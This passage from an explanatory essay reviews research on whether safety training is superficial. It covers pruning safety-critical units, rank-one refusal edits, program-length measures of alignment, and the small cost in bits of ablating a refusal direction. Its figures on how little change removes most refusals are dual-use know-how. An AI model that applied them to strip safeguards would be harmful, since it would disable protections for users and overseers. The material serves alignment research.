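To find that part, the researchers estimated how much each neuron and input channel of two chat models contributed to safety and to general ability, then removed whole groups of them. Removing the 1.3 per cent of Llama 2 7B's units that mattered mainly for safety raised the success rate of harmful requests from 18 to 84 per cent when the model had no system prompt, and lowered its average score on general benchmarks from 58.3 to 56.9. In Llama 3 8B, removing 1.4 per cent raised the success rate from 29 to 93 per cent and lowered the benchmark average from 61.2 to 57.6. Removing the 14.8 per cent of Llama 2's units that seemed redundant raised the success rate by only one point.

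These results show that safety in the finished models depends on a few units, but not that a few units would be enough to build it. A classification with only two possible answers can still be hard, as when a doctor decides whether a mole is cancerous.

To study what safety training changes, Li and Kim compared instruction-following models with and without it. They gave each model a harmful request alone, the same request followed by the start of a refusal, and the same request followed by the start of a harmful answer. They then measured how far the model's activations on the request alone were from its activations on the other two. The activations on the request alone were closer to those for the refusal in models with safety training, and closer to those for the harmful answer in models without it. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not enough to establish their hypothesis, since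 safety training may make other changes that the hypothesis doesn't cover.

In their summary of the 2026 version, Li and Kim also report an experiment that started from a base model, LLaMA 7B. They say that they fine-tuned only its redundant units, about 20 per cent of its parameters, using supervised fine-tuning alone, and achieved alignment without the usual loss of general ability. Twenty per cent of that model is still more than a billion weights, so the result is better evidence of where the changes can go than of how small they can be.

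In a follow-up, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) trace superficial safety to the assumption that models will learn this classification implicitly during training. If models often fail to learn it well, the classification may not be so simple.

### A rank-one change to the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthened refusal with a much smaller edit. They computed a refusal direction s from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Then they changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream by adding a rank-one matrix, which is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row:

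W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here α sets the strength and w̄ is the average of W's rows. For an input x, the new output is

W′x = Wx + α (w̄ · x) s

Because w̄ is the average row of W, w̄ · x is the average of the numbers in Wx. Suppose W has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 2), and x is (1, 1). Then Wx is (1, 5), which averages 3. With s = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.1, the edit adds 0.1 × 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.24), and the output becomes (1.18, 5.24). The size of the added vector varies with the input, but the formula doesn't specifically make it larger for harmful requests.

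The edit still increased refusals of harmful requests much more than refusals of harmless ones. The last two models in the table are from the Dolphin series, which its developers fine-tuned to ignore safety.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 |
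| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 |
| Dolphin 3.0, Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0 → 86.0 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
| Dolphin 3.0, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

A uniform push along s can make a model refuse disguised harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, if the model already separates the two groups. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along s is greater than 4. A disguised harmful request has a component of 3.5 and a harmless one has 1.4, so the model answers both. A push of 1 raises them to 4.5 and 2.4, and the model now refuses only the harmful one. The gap of 2.1 between them was there before the edit. Much stronger steering, such as Joad and colleagues used, raises both requests above the threshold. The harmless requests in this test were everyday instructions, most of them presumably far below the threshold, so the model would probably refuse more harmless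 requests if they were borderline.

The Dolphin models initially gave no usable direction, so Abu Shairah and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models to reject harmful requests, computed the direction, and then removed the prompt. When they computed the direction without the prompt, the edit made three of the four Dolphin models less safe. The direction seems to have come from the models' ability to follow a written rule about what to refuse. The researchers did not try the method on base models.

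### Measuring the change by the length of a program

These experiments limit different quantities, so their results are hard to compare. A correction with 131 million numbers, a fifth of the weights, a rank-one edit and LIMA's thousand examples are all small by some standard. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use program length to measure such changes on one scale.

They begin with a task, which consists of possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. They then define two lengths, both in bits:

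C(task, score) = the shortest program that reaches the score

C(task, score | model) = the shortest program that reaches it when it can also use the model's weights

A program that solves 90 per cent of school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would need rules for reading English, planning a solution and calculating. With a good model, the program could just load the weights, add a short prompt and print the answer. The difference in length between the two programs is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

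In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with one. The researchers found no principled way to define "short" or to set the score a program must reach, so they measure how the score rises with program length.

In their experiments, programs run on a Python interpreter, and standard software libraries count as part of the machine. The length of a program is the length of its script plus any data or weights that it stores. They count each stored weight as 16 bits. Text costs less, because the program can use the model to compress it. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about

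−log₂ p bits

so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10. Examples that the model finds predictable are nearly free, while examples full of new facts are expensive.

Rough estimates show how some familiar methods compare on the common scale. They do not come from the experiments, and they exclude the scripts and assume that text compresses to 3 bits per token.

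| Method | What the program stores | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL prompt | 1,011 tokens | 3,000 bits |
| Rank-one edit to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 8,192 numbers | 131,000 bits |
| LIMA's training set | 750,000 tokens | 2.3 million bits |
| Corrected output layer for Llama 2 7B | 131 million numbers | 2.1 billion bits |

Counting changed weights can greatly overestimate how much a model has learned. Storing changes to 2 per cent of the parameters takes about a thousand times as many bits as storing a thousand examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a method called BitDelta, which compresses the effect of fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter. For the 3B model SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, while the mathematics training set they used compresses to about 30 million. A program that stores the training set and repeats the fine-tuning is therefore about a hundred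 times shorter than one that stores the compressed result.

The measure counts only the length of the finished program. It leaves out computing time and the work of finding a good prompt or collecting good examples. Lambert objected to the hypothesis by arguing that post-training takes a great deal of work, which can be true even if the result fits in a few kilobytes.

### Results for mathematics, translation and instructions

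Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. For most experiments they used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pre-training. The Olmo 3 checkpoints come before the late stage that included instruction-following data, so they are better evidence than the finished base models would have been.

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent. A 3,992-bit program raised the 7B version's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU is a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation.

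Most of those 4,358 bits are probably code. The prompting scripts take up 3,704 bits without a prompt. If the program was one of these scripts, as the shortest successful programs generally were, the prompt took about 650 bits, or 80 bytes. That is almost certainly too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the prompt must have led it to use arithmetic it had already learned in pre-training. This fits the claim about origin well.

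The best method depended on the length of the program. The shortest programs on the curve used prompts and brought modest gains, longer ones fine-tuned the model on some of the training examples, and the longest stored new weights. On this account, training on few examples, training few parameters and prompting are all ways of searching for a short program.

The researchers then compared models before and after post-training. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on IFEval, a test of instructions such as "use only lowercase". It also sharply shortened the programs needed for strong scores. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6 per cent, and 25 million to reach its best on IFEval. After post-training, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved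 scores.

This reduction doesn't mean that post-training was a small change. A program for the post-trained model can be short because the model's weights already contain the necessary information, and Olmo 3's post-training drew on about 180 gigabytes of text. The 5 million bits are a better guide to what one task required. Training for these particular tests also partly explains the reduction, since both post-training mixtures included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. The researchers acknowledge this overlap and ran the comparison on two further tasks to separate the effects.

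### Replies to earlier objections

Raghavendra and colleagues had argued against the hypothesis because scores kept rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a task's complexity depends on the target score. A program of 1.2 million bits, the size of an ordinary image file, brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4 per cent on GSM8K, and much longer programs did not substantially improve on that. Reaching a perfect score might take far more information, but that would not change how much is needed to reach 78 per cent.

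The reply is sound, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to refute. If the hypothesis doesn't fix a program length or a score, a critic who finds a task that needs a long program has found only one point on the curve relating the two. The hypothesis becomes a matter of degree, which may be what the evidence supports.

Their second reply concerns the correction to the output layer. Chen and colleagues had concluded that mathematics needs more than superficial knowledge, because the correction left a gap. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3 7B and got neither short programs nor high accuracy. They also see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to linear changes to the last layer.

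The two groups are measuring different things. A prompt of a few hundred bits contains very little information, yet it affects the activations in every layer. The pastry example still shows that a better output layer can't replace better processing in the earlier layers, but it doesn't show that improving this processing takes much information.

### Upper bounds only

No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so every measured length is only an upper bound. On GSM8K, the pre-trained SmolLM3 kept improving with longer programs until they reached 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of all 3 billion of its weights at 16 bits each, because the program contains a complete second model. The training set for that second model compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle be over a thousand times shorter.

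The researchers also tried to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few stored weights, but this didn't help. They can't tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was a poor one.

The length of the shortest program that does a task without any model is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows the shortest way to write, say, a school mathematics solver from scratch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore can't calculate how much information a model contains about a task. It is reasonable to assume that these tasks are complex without a model, but the paper doesn't measure that complexity.

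### A refusal direction in bits

None of their tasks tested refusal. The calculation that follows applies their counting rules to it, and is not one of their results.

In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, a refusal direction takes

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

or about 8 kilobytes. The script that ablates it would add a few thousand bits. An 8B model's weights take about 128 billion bits, so the direction is roughly one two-millionth of the model.

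A program could instead store the requests used to compute the direction and recompute it. A hundred requests of 15 tokens each, at a generous 5 bits per token, take 7,500 bits. However, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction is not enough in Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more. Five directions would still take only about 40 kilobytes. The number of directions may depend on the wording of the training data, given what Labunets found about repetitive openings.

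For many chat models, a change that removes most refusals can be described in a few kilobytes at most. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a related use for their measure: estimating how much releasing a model's weights shortens the program needed for a harmful task.

### Why removing refusal is different from creating it

It's tempting to conclude that safety training added only about 8 kilobytes. But the two lengths in question are

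C(answer harmful requests | chat model)

C(refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones | base model)

They involve different tasks and different models, and a small value for the first puts no limit on the second.

An email program might have a spam filter of 100,000 lines. The filter scores each message, and its last line moves high-scoring messages to a junk folder. Deleting that line disables the filter, and specifying which line to delete takes about 17 bits. Adding the filter to a program that never had one could take all 100,000 lines.

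Ablation works in much the same way, because it removes the component along r however the model calculated it. Restoring refusal would require the right value of the component for each request, large for forging a passport and small for renewing one, and r doesn't contain those values.

There is a general bound on the second length, but it doesn't involve ablation. A program could rebuild the chat model from the base model and then run it, so

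C(selective refusal | base model) ≤ length of a description of the chat model, given the base model + a short script

In the worst case, describing the change made by post-training takes the chat model's complete set of weights, about 14 gigabytes for a 7B model. The true length of the description could be anywhere from a few bytes to several gigabytes, and the 8-kilobyte refusal direction doesn't narrow this range.

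The size of the change depends on what the base model already contains. Suppose the other email program already calculates a spam score and uses it to sort messages by colour. One new line could then filter out the junk, so creating the filter would take as little code as disabling it. If a base model already represents harm in a form that its later layers can use, a short program might likewise be enough to connect that representation to refusal. If post-training has to build the representation too, the program may be much longer.

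### Experiments that start without refusal

An experiment on creating refusal has to start from a model that mostly lacks it, and score the model on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Without the second condition, the task is trivial. This program of 32 characters, or 256 bits, refuses every harmful request and needs no model at all:

print("I can't help with that.")

A program that refuses every request scores 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A strong enough constant push towards refusal makes a language model behave the same way, so steering a base model until it refuses everything doesn't count as creating selective refusal.

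URIAL comes closest to a useful bound on the size of the change. Its prompt takes about 3,000 bits and a script takes 3,704, less than a kilobyte in all. Chen and colleagues found that it cut the harmful answers of the Llama 2 7B base model from 66 to 7 per cent, and Lin and colleagues had found that the prompted model also answered ordinary requests well. Creating refusal of blatant requests in this base model may therefore take no more information than removing it from the chat model. This is a much better argument that the change is small than the size of the refusal direction is.

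This bound applies only to obvious cases, and a program that handles disguised requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous could be much longer. It also applies to only one model. When Chen and colleagues gave the same prompt to a Qwen base model, the model often ended its response immediately, so they reported no scores for it. And the prompt may produce refusals through a different mechanism from the one that post-training builds, so the bound is on the size of the task rather than the size of the change developers made.

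The corrected output layer also tests what post-training creates. It gives a far weaker bound in bits, but it shows that the base model's final vectors contained enough information to recognise AdvBench requests.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copies parts of a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training and measures how much refusal moves with them. In two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, MLP weights transferred more refusal than attention weights, and the middle layers mattered most. Some of the MLPs' effect could be due to their size, because in Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model for one pair, they have about four times as many parameters as the attention components. The other pair started from a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1, so that model had already been through one kind of post-training. Still, if refusal moves with large blocks of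 weights in the middle of the network, safety training in these models probably did more than adjust the final choice of words, even though a change to the output layer can produce a similar result.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the selectivity of refusals depended on the order of training. The researchers fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests and questions whose answers the models didn't know. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests at a high rate but lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. When it came second, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept their other abilities. A program that stores both datasets needs just one extra bit to specify their order, and in these experiments that bit determined whether the models refused selectively or suppressed answers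 in general.
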